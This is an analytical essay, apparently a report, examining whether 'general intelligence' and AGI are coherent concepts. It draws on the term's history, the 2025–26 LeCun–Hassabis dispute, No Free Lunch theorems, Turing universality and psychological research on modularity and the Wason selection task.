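# Is general intelligence a meaningful concept? Human specialisation and the shifting definitions of AGI

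## What people mean by "general intelligence"

General intelligence is the supposed ability of a mind to cope with many kinds of problems rather than just one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has this ability. Most people assume that humans have it and pocket calculators do not. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether the phrase names a single property that people have and machines might acquire. Critics of the concept argue that the human mind may itself be specialised, that it is the only agreed example of general intelligence, and that the standard for machines has shifted as they have improved.

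The question became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, was among those who objected, arguing that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support such a judgement (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Brockman had partly conceded this at that briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

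Astra is a large language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, the program guesses the next word of a text, and a computer compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the values slightly so that later guesses improve. After enough of these corrections, the program can continue almost any text, which lets it answer a question, write a letter or draft computer code. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that guessing the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

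Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that the best models eventually pass 90 per cent on a given test. The test then no longer separates good models from better ones, and researchers replace it, often within months.

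### Three senses of the phrase

"General intelligence" can mean a trait on which people differ. In most schools, pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in history too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described the same pattern in mental tests, and psychologists summarise it with a statistic called the g factor. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, compares this to athletic tests, where people's results also correlate and could be used to compute a factor for physical fitness. Such a factor ranks people against one another. It does not measure how many of all possible physical feats the human body can manage, and even the fittest person cannot breathe under water. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point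 about g, which describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no differences for g to summarise, even though nobody would have lost any ability.

The phrase can also mean breadth, or how many different kinds of task someone or something can do. A handyman who mends taps, hangs doors and rewires lamps has breadth, even if a specialist would do each job better. Breadth is separate from skill. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

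General intelligence can also mean adaptability, which is how quickly and with how little effort one learns a task without having prepared for it. Suppose two people try an unfamiliar card game, and by the end of the evening one plays well while the other is still asking about the rules. Neither knew the game beforehand, so what they could already do does not explain the difference. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense, to mean a capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. A baby has a great deal of this capacity but very little breadth, whereas a collection of ten thousand specialised programs would have great breadth but adapt poorly to new tasks.

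Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models some years ago, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and would learn better from far less text. The two could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether they are generally intelligent, since Agüera y Arcas emphasises the range of tasks and Bach emphasises how much text a system needs to learn them.

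An argument about general intelligence fails if it switches between senses of the term. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence has much evolutionary value, but first sets out the usual case in its favour. In that case, general intelligence is a "meta-capability", an ability to acquire further abilities, and the economic evidence for its power is that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's schooling, income and occupation. This evidence concerns differences between people, however, and not the adaptability that nearly all of them share. A test could predict income just as well in a species able to learn only a dozen things, so long as its members learned them unequally well. Klotz objects that such evidence covers only short-term advantages within one species, which is part of the problem.

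### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates the conference to November 1997. Gubrud feared that automated factories and armies would destabilise the balance between great powers, and he needed a name for the kind of AI that could run them. He defined it as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, gain general knowledge and reason with it, and stand in for human intelligence in practically any part of industrial or military operations.

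Gubrud added that such a system need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as it could replace people at work, for example in managing a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The first definition therefore included both a comparison with the human brain and an economic and military test, and a machine might meet one but not the other. Gubrud expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

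Gubrud's paper had little influence on the term's later spread. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, under the working title "Real AI". In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel admitted that this title was bound to annoy colleagues, since narrow AI is also real AI. A narrow system is built for a single task or family of tasks, such as playing chess. Goertzel asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. A workshop in Bethesda followed in 2006, and a yearly conference began in Memphis in 2008.

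Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, also explains why the editors passed over "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred name. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for a chess machine as strong as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel counts the new term's connection with the g factor among its merits. But that connection made the name ambiguous, because the book concerned machines with broad abilities, while g describes how people's test scores vary together. Krakauer observes that AI researchers went on to debate general intelligence largely without reference to the psychological literature, where the phrase refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to their number.

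Goertzel also acknowledged that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, because every system is better at some problems than at others. On this view, generality comes in degrees, which answers the complaint that nothing is perfectly general but leaves open how to measure those degrees.

### Four questions to ask of the concept

People who call AGI a meaningless term may be making any of several different complaints. This report uses four questions to distinguish these complaints and to assess each of the cases below, from chess programs to contract clauses.

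One question is whether general intelligence can be measured. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review from the AGI Society, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that there is no such thing as a "general task", so nobody can be good at tasks in general, and that the idea of a truly general AI system is incoherent unless one qualifies the word "general".

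Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, however, use an invented example to show one way of qualifying it. Two agents each attempt 24 test items, four in each of six tasks, and each solves 15. Agent A solves at least one item in every task, while agent B fails two tasks completely, so A looks more general. Sorting the same items by difficulty makes B look more general. B solves the easy items reliably and does worse as they get harder, whereas A fails some items at every level of difficulty and misses every item from one subject area. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. The area under the curve, ∫ψ(h)dh, is the agent's capability. Its generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, and is highest when the agent succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and at nothing beyond it. The method can score a single agent without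 comparing it to a population, but somebody still has to choose the difficulty scale.

A measurement is more useful if it also predicts something that nobody has measured yet. Among people, g does rather well by this standard. Krakauer cites evidence that it predicts job performance, education and health. The evidence for machines is weaker. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, with their positions on LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences. The models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily the ones that people preferred, and the scores did not carry over reliably to practical tasks such as answering questions. The second finding matters more, because popularity with users is a poor measure of competence, while a test of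 general ability loses much of its purpose if it doesn't predict performance on ordinary tasks. The paper concludes that evaluators should drop "intelligence" and measure breadth of performance directly.

Applying the concept to non-humans also risks circular reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats people as the only existing example of general intelligence, takes its list of abilities from more than a century of research on human mental tests, and gives a machine a score between 0 and 100 per cent. The score shows how closely a machine matches the abilities of an educated adult. It cannot show whether the adult's intelligence is general, because the adult is the standard. A list based on the abilities of bats would put echolocation near the top, and people would score badly on it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people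 differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. Test designers can fix this second problem by stating which people they mean and what tools those people may use, but the test would still be circular.

Finally, if AGI is a sound concept, the same system should not qualify under one reasonable definition and fail under another. OpenAI has defined AGI in its charter as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere as systems "generally smarter than humans". A machine could meet the first definition by doing office work cheaply and well, yet fail the second because it is poor at much else that people call smart.

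Judgements about whether a machine is intelligent can also change over time. Critics speak of moving the goalposts when people change what counts as intelligence after a machine has met the earlier standard. The change is sometimes fair, since the way a machine passes a test may show that the test never measured what its designers hoped. But it makes results from different years hard to compare. Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks is only 42 per cent full, partly because researchers did not run the oldest tests on late models and the newest tests did not exist for early ones. A higher score in a later year may reflect a more general machine or just a different test.

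A concept can do badly on some of these questions and still be useful. Doctors use the idea of health although nobody can say exactly where it ends. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) note that disagreement over the meaning of privacy has helped the concept adapt to new technology. They still want researchers to give up AGI as a guiding goal, because the shared word creates an illusion of agreement. They list eight notions of generality in use within machine learning alone.

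The term's early history offers some evidence that a loose definition can be useful. Goertzel recalled to Muehlhauser that the 2006 workshop brought out many researchers who had kept quiet about their interest in such machines for fear of their reputations, and that the conferences deliberately stayed neutral about methods. A loose term suited that purpose, but it is a greater liability once money, forecasts or legal duties depend on whether it applies.

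## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Both statements appear in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

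LeCun had made the complaint before. Columbia Engineering reports that he said he hated the term AGI in a talk at Columbia University. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he told a Paris event in February 2025 that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, which is also the French word for "friend".

On the podcast, LeCun's main example was chess. Playing well requires looking ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, and people have too little memory to search much of it, so computers beat them easily. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he argued that a general system, given enough time, memory and data, could in theory learn anything a computer program could work out, and he counted both human brains and large AI models as approximately such systems. He found it remarkable that people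 had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered in two publications in early 2026. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google published in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he joked that if people really had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. A February paper he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv contains the fullest version of the argument.

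### The charge of circularity

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish two claims about human generality. The first, about breadth, is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as making plans, moving around and recognising objects. The second, about adaptability, is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because people use the range of human abilities as their standard of generality and then find that humans meet it.

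They think the mistake is easy to make because evolution made the skills that mattered for survival feel effortless. A toddler crosses a cluttered room without thinking, yet engineers needed decades to get robots to do the same. Chess is hard for people but easier for computers. AI researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, and it means that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for other kinds of minds.

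Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a programmer can now easily write a program that plays far better. In their view, people can adapt superbly to the tasks that mattered in their evolution but cannot reach a high level at many others.

The example shows that humans play chess poorly by the standards of machines, but not that human intelligence is narrow. A person who has never seen a chessboard can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a sensible game some weeks later, and can also learn to cook, drive and speak Portuguese. The $30 gadget plays better chess but can't learn any of these things. A person can therefore lose to a specialised machine and still have broad, adaptable intelligence. The loss would count against generality only if "general" meant being the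 best at everything, and no known system, including the gadget, meets that definition.

The circularity charge succeeds against definitions that use human abilities as a checklist, including the one in *A Definition of AGI*. Goldfeder and colleagues quote a similar definition from Hassabis, who described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". But his December reply to LeCun relied on the ability to learn anything computable, a standard that doesn't refer to humans and that humans might fail to meet. Goldfeder and colleagues say humans do fail it. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which the paper calls far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention. They can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, though whether that fraction is small in a sense that matters depends on some mathematics.

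### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence because of the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results about the limits of learning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. A learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and must guess the rest. If every possible way of assigning answers to inputs is equally likely, the learner's expected error rate on the unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, every learner is wrong half the time on average.

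An example with three inputs shows why. Suppose a forager finds three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. A guidebook covers the first two, and the forager has to guess about the third. The table compares a rule that assumes the third mushroom is like the second with a rule that assumes it is the opposite.

| Mushroom 1 | Mushroom 2 | Mushroom 3 (unseen) | Guess "same as 2" | Guess "opposite of 2" |
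|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

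Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better. However the guidebook classifies the first two mushrooms, two cases remain. The third mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right in only one of them.

The result depends on treating all eight cases as equally likely. Suppose instead that mushrooms 2 and 3 grew in the same patch, and that mushrooms from the same patch match nine times out of ten. The "same" rule is then right 90 per cent of the time and the "opposite" rule 10 per cent. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with a sky that has been blue every day for a thousand years. Under the theorem's premise, green is still as likely as blue tomorrow, because past observations carry no information about new ones, and so neither humans nor machines could learn in such a world.

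Computer scientists can describe how much structure a world has using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of data. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that if all strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance that one can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). For 20 bits, that is less than one in 500,000. The no free lunch theorem's average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over random noise, on which even a perfect learner could only guess.

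The problems people actually want to solve are different, and Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that these problems have similar structure even across unrelated fields. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images, and gave them to convolutional networks, a kind of neural network designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial layout for such a network to exploit, but the networks still found patterns, and Goldblum and colleagues could prove that the networks' accuracy on unseen data would be better than chance. The networks' preference for simple patterns was apparently useful well outside the field they were built for.

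That preference doesn't guarantee success. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with what it has seen. It has to label the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is each string's first digit. If it sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0, so it concludes that the label is always 0 and gets the other eight wrong. It would probably find the right rule if it saw a random selection of strings. Even a learner suited to every kind of structured problem therefore needs varied experience. This learner is also an idealisation, because no real computer can always find the simplest rule.

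The theorem therefore shows only that a learner must favour some problems over others, which Hassabis had already conceded, and not that the favoured problems form a narrow range. LeCun told Manyika that a system can learn only "a small number of tasks" efficiently. This is correct as a fraction of all possible tasks, but nearly all the excluded ones resemble predicting coin tosses. LeCun came close to this point in the same answer when he remarked that almost everything is random under any measure of complexity.

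Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task would approach zero. This would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who spends a few years learning to read can then learn history, cookery and law more easily. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another, but reply that training on one task sometimes makes a system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. They also point to AlphaFold, a specialist system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the same AI should not both predict how proteins fold and do our laundry.

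Goldblum and colleagues interpret the history of machine learning in the opposite way. Researchers once designed separate methods for images, language and tables of data, and have since replaced many of them with a single type of network, the transformer. This is evidence that one design can work for many kinds of data, but a separately trained specialist may still beat a general system at its own task. Which does better depends on how much the tasks have in common and how much capacity is available. Researchers have to test this by experiment, because a theorem about all possible tasks cannot settle it.

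### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun makes another mathematical argument in an earlier interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He assumes that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either active or inactive. A visual judgement such as "there is a cat here" is then a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of active fibres. Three fibres would have 2^3 = 8 patterns and, since each pattern could receive either answer, 2^8 = 256 rules. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number 301,030 digits long, and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. The transcript leaves out an exponent and gives the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, but this mistake only understates LeCun's case.

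LeCun says the visual cortex can compute only a tiny sliver of these rules, and arithmetic supports this claim. If 10^16 bits are enough to describe every connection in a brain, there are at most 2^(10^16) different brains of that kind. If each computes one rule, together they compute at most that many, while the total number of rules is about 2^(10^301,030). Even if describing a brain took a trillion times more bits, the inner exponent would rise only from 16 to 28, and the fraction of rules that brains could compute would still be practically zero.

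But every physical object fails this test, even a thermostat. Writing down one typical rule would take about 2^1,000,000 bits, while a computer that stored one bit on each atom in the observable universe would hold very roughly 10^80. The count therefore shows that people could not learn literally every function, but it gives no reason to call them more specialised than anything else.

Elsewhere in the interview, LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive at distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to others nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. By contrast, a neural network in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer would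 learn equally well from scrambled pictures, provided that they were all scrambled in the same way.

This thought experiment involves a specific assumption built into the brain, that nearby things belong together, and a different learner that doesn't make it. Unlike the count, it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Even if the prediction is right, it concerns one part of the brain and how well that part can learn. LeCun compares the cortex with a convolutional network, and Goldblum and colleagues found that such networks can still learn something from data with no spatial layout.

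LeCun also suggests that people overlook their limits because they cannot imagine problems outside their comprehension. In his example of a container of gas, physicists can write equations for pressure, volume and temperature, and they treat the individual motions of the molecules as heat. LeCun thinks it quite possible that those motions have a strong structure that humans are not built to perceive. If many such patterns exist, human intelligence is narrow in a way that matters, because these patterns, unlike random functions, could be learned by some other mind. But we cannot work out how many exist by counting functions, and LeCun offers the gas example only as a possibility.

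### Turing machines

Hassabis's formal argument goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Turing showed that one such machine could imitate all the others if its tape began with a description of the machine to imitate. Computer scientists call a device Turing-universal if it could imitate any of these machines given unlimited memory and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time qualifies, because anyone who can follow simple instructions can carry out any program by hand.

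Universality is a poor mark of general intelligence because ordinary computers have it too. The processor inside LeCun's $30 chess gadget could run any program if someone gave it the instructions and enough memory, and nobody thinks the gadget is generally intelligent. The counting argument is too strict a test because nothing can pass it, but universality is too weak, since machines that can learn nothing on their own would pass.

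Running a program is also different from discovering one. Suppose a chess program needs ten billion simple steps to choose a move. A person doing one step per second, without sleeping, would play superbly but take more than 300 years over each move. The person wouldn't need to know that the symbols had anything to do with chess. The intelligence would belong mostly to whoever wrote the program. Hassabis did speak of learning as well as computing, but universality guarantees only that a suitable program could run on the brain. Adaptability concerns the separate question of whether a brain would find that program from a realistic amount of experience.

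The argument has some force against LeCun because it shows that people could in principle perform any computable task, and that their limits are speed, memory and the ability to find the right method. People have extended these limits considerably with writing, mathematics and computers. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the limits are what matter in practice, since a chess player, for example, has to play against a clock. Once both sides agree to consider limited resources, however, generality becomes a matter of degree, which depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it has.

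### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful definition of the field's goal. The definition should be feasible, so that someone could in theory build what it describes. It should be consistent, so that a definition of something "general" actually describes something general. It should also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress.

They then go through well-known definitions and reject every one. They consider Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which concerns success in all computable environments, unfeasible, along with a definition from Google DeepMind researchers that requires broad generality and performance at or above human level. They reject the standard of a well-educated adult, Hassabis's "any cognitive task" and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills as inconsistent, because each refers to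 humans or to a limited range of tasks. They list OpenAI's phrase about economically valuable work twice, once mistakenly crediting it to the DeepMind researchers, and reject it first as inconsistent and then as impossible to assess. These verdicts are compatible, since Goldfeder and colleagues say that some definitions fail in several ways and that they list only one, but the repetition suggests that the categories fit loosely.

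A deeper problem is that no definition of general intelligence could meet the first two conditions, because Goldfeder and colleagues take "general" to mean covering every task. A definition that covers every task is then unfeasible, and one that covers fewer is inconsistent. The rejections follow from this reading of the word, so we learn little from them about the definitions. If generality comes in degrees, as Goertzel accepted, a definition can cover a wide but limited range of tasks without contradicting itself, just as a general store need not sell every product.

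They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This has advantages over a fixed list of abilities because it favours learning over stored knowledge and counts abilities that humans lack.

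But this definition has several of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. The phrase "any task humans can do" makes humans the minimum standard, even though they object to treating human performance as the natural reference point. It also sets a strange target for tasks that people already do perfectly. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a machine could exceed that adult only by playing faster.

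The other half of the definition depends on utility, which is meant to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates but leave the choice to others. If utility means economic value, SAI moves towards the OpenAI definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues reject. If it means whatever society agrees is important, the definition will change as opinions change, and two evaluators could disagree about whether the same machine qualifies.

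Speed is also hard to measure, because a tester has to decide which new tasks to use, how much data and computing power to allow, and how well the system must perform before it counts as having learned. A test of learning "any task humans can do" must also sample from the same ever-growing set of tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues object to in tests based on performance. Nor does speed alone measure range. A system that learned card games in seconds but could learn nothing else would score well on card games, and only a varied set of tests would show how narrow it was. The paper's introduction includes the range of learnable tasks in adaptability, but the formal measure covers only speed.

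### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. After setting out the No Free Lunch argument, LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with", and had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Hassabis expects such machines too. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, each said separately that existing large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. They differ more over timing. LeCun had dismissed predictions of AGI within a year or two as delusional. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said later in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years.

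LeCun has not settled on a term either. He used "Advanced Machine Intelligence" in Paris and "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in the February paper. He recommended "artificial super intelligence" to Manyika on the grounds that it requires no assumptions about the nature of human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a field's name for its goal affects what researchers build, and that believing human intelligence is general leads them to imitate people instead of filling the gaps in what people can do. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but a laboratory could act on it and still call its goal AGI.

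One factual disagreement remains. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. In his remark about hunter-gatherers, Hassabis points to calculus, aircraft and chess, which fall outside that range. LeCun could answer that people invent only what human minds can grasp, so a list of human inventions will always make those minds look general. One could also credit the Boeing 747 to thousands of people building on centuries of written knowledge rather than to any single brain. Still, human brains have changed little since people were hunter-gatherers, while the range of things people can learn to do has grown enormously. Any account of the mind as specialised has to explain this growth, and neither theorems about all possible functions nor Turing machines with unlimited tape help much.

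## How specialised the human mind is, and what one example can show

Psychologists disagree about whether people learn calculus and chess with one flexible ability or with many specialised ones that evolved for other purposes. They call a mental ability domain-specific if it solves one kind of problem, such as recognising faces, and domain-general if it solves many kinds. The evidence comes from visual illusions, logic puzzles, brain scans and the effects of brain damage.

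### Modules

In a 1983 book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out an influential theory that parts of the mind are modules, specialised systems that handle a narrow range of inputs quickly and automatically. The most important of the nine features he listed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is that a module cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to the illusion, however, so experience still has some influence on such systems.

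Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but that deciding what to believe did not, because any piece of knowledge might be relevant. A doctor may diagnose a puzzling fever by remembering that the patient keeps parrots. A system without access to such facts would miss the diagnosis.

Evolutionary psychologists took the idea of specialisation much further. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) argued that the mind contains many special-purpose mechanisms, not just a few powerful general ones. Humans spent more than 99 per cent of their history as hunter-gatherers, and they faced the same problems, such as finding food and trading favours, for thousands of generations. Cosmides and her collaborator John Tooby argued that a mechanism with built-in assumptions about one of these problems would solve it faster and more reliably than a general reasoner, so natural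 selection would favour it. Critics reply that a few general mechanisms might do just as well if they could use a library of specialised programs, just as one cook with many recipes can replace many cooks who each know one dish.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that much of the dispute over modularity is a misunderstanding. Fodor's modules are the parts of the mind that lie outside a person's control, whereas evolutionary psychologists use "module" for any part with its own function. In this weaker sense, every part of the mind could be a module and human intelligence could still be general, just as a workshop full of specialised tools can produce all kinds of furniture. Specialised parts limit breadth only if together they cover few tasks, and they limit adaptability only if people cannot combine them for new tasks. A better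 test of specialisation is whether people reason well only about problems their ancestors faced.

### The Wason selection task

Cosmides looked for evidence in a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

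The answer is A and 5. The A card breaks the rule if the number behind it is not 2, and the 5 card breaks it if the letter behind it is A. The 2 card cannot break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 2. Most people choose A and 2, or A alone, and only about 10 per cent get it right, according to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*.

In another version, the participant is a police officer in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Four cards each show a customer's drink or age: beer, Coke, 24 and 16. The correct choices are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same, but *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) reports that more than half of participants usually solve puzzles of this type.

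Cosmides explains the gap by arguing that humans evolved a mechanism for spotting cheats, because cooperation would have collapsed if people could take benefits without giving anything in return. In the bar, the beer is the benefit and the age limit is the requirement. Everyone knows about drinking ages, so familiarity might also explain the result. To test this, Cosmides invented a tribe in which men could eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they had a facial tattoo. Most participants still correctly picked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people instead learn a general scheme for reasoning about permissions. Cosmides ran eight tests to separate her theory from these rival explanations and reported that all eight supported hers.

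Sperber and Girotto doubt that the puzzle measures reasoning at all. They think people choose the cards that seem relevant, given the wording and the story, and that this intuition happens to be right in the bar and wrong with letters and numbers. If so, experimenters should be able to raise or lower success without mentioning cheats. In one experiment, the prince of an imaginary country boasts that everyone of working age there has a job. This brings to mind unemployed people, who would prove him wrong. In a second version, the prince says that everyone over 65 is without a job. Another experiment used a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera immunisation. Some participants checked both whether travellers had obeyed the rule while it was in force and whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it after it had lapsed.

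| Rule | Participants choosing the logically correct cards |
|---|---|
| Letters and numbers | about 10% |
| Drinking age | more than 50% |
| Everyone of working age has a job | 70% |
| Everyone over 65 is without a job | 25% |
| Cholera immunisation, rule in force | 62% |
| Cholera immunisation, rule no longer in force | 15% |

The cholera results fit either theory, because nobody cheats by ignoring a lapsed rule. The prince's boast is harder for Cosmides to explain, because it involves neither a benefit nor a cheat. She and her colleagues replied that general comprehension handles such cases, while the specialised mechanism takes over when a story involves a social contract. That may be true, but if people can do this well without the specialised mechanism, their success on the bar problem is poor evidence that the mechanism exists. Sperber and Girotto's account does not support a general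 reasoner either, because it attributes the sense of relevance to another evolved module, which helps people understand what speakers mean.

Differences between people offer another kind of evidence. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 people 70 versions of the puzzle. Participants solved social problems more often and more quickly than arbitrary ones, as Cosmides would expect. But those who did well on one type tended to do well on the others, and their overall accuracy correlated with g. People therefore seem to use some common ability even on problems that suit them, although that ability might just be reading the question carefully.

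### Moravec's paradox

Another argument for specialisation is Moravec's paradox, the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not draw boxes around the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec attributed the mismatch to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

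In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair selection of tasks. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss such tasks because they find them uninteresting, and leaving them out makes it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was once a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines, but it improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, so the delay had much to do with hardware.

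This criticism is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict what machines will master next. But a single pair of tasks like Erdil's is enough to show that human abilities are uneven, although people do eventually learn arithmetic.

### Abilities that serve many kinds of problem

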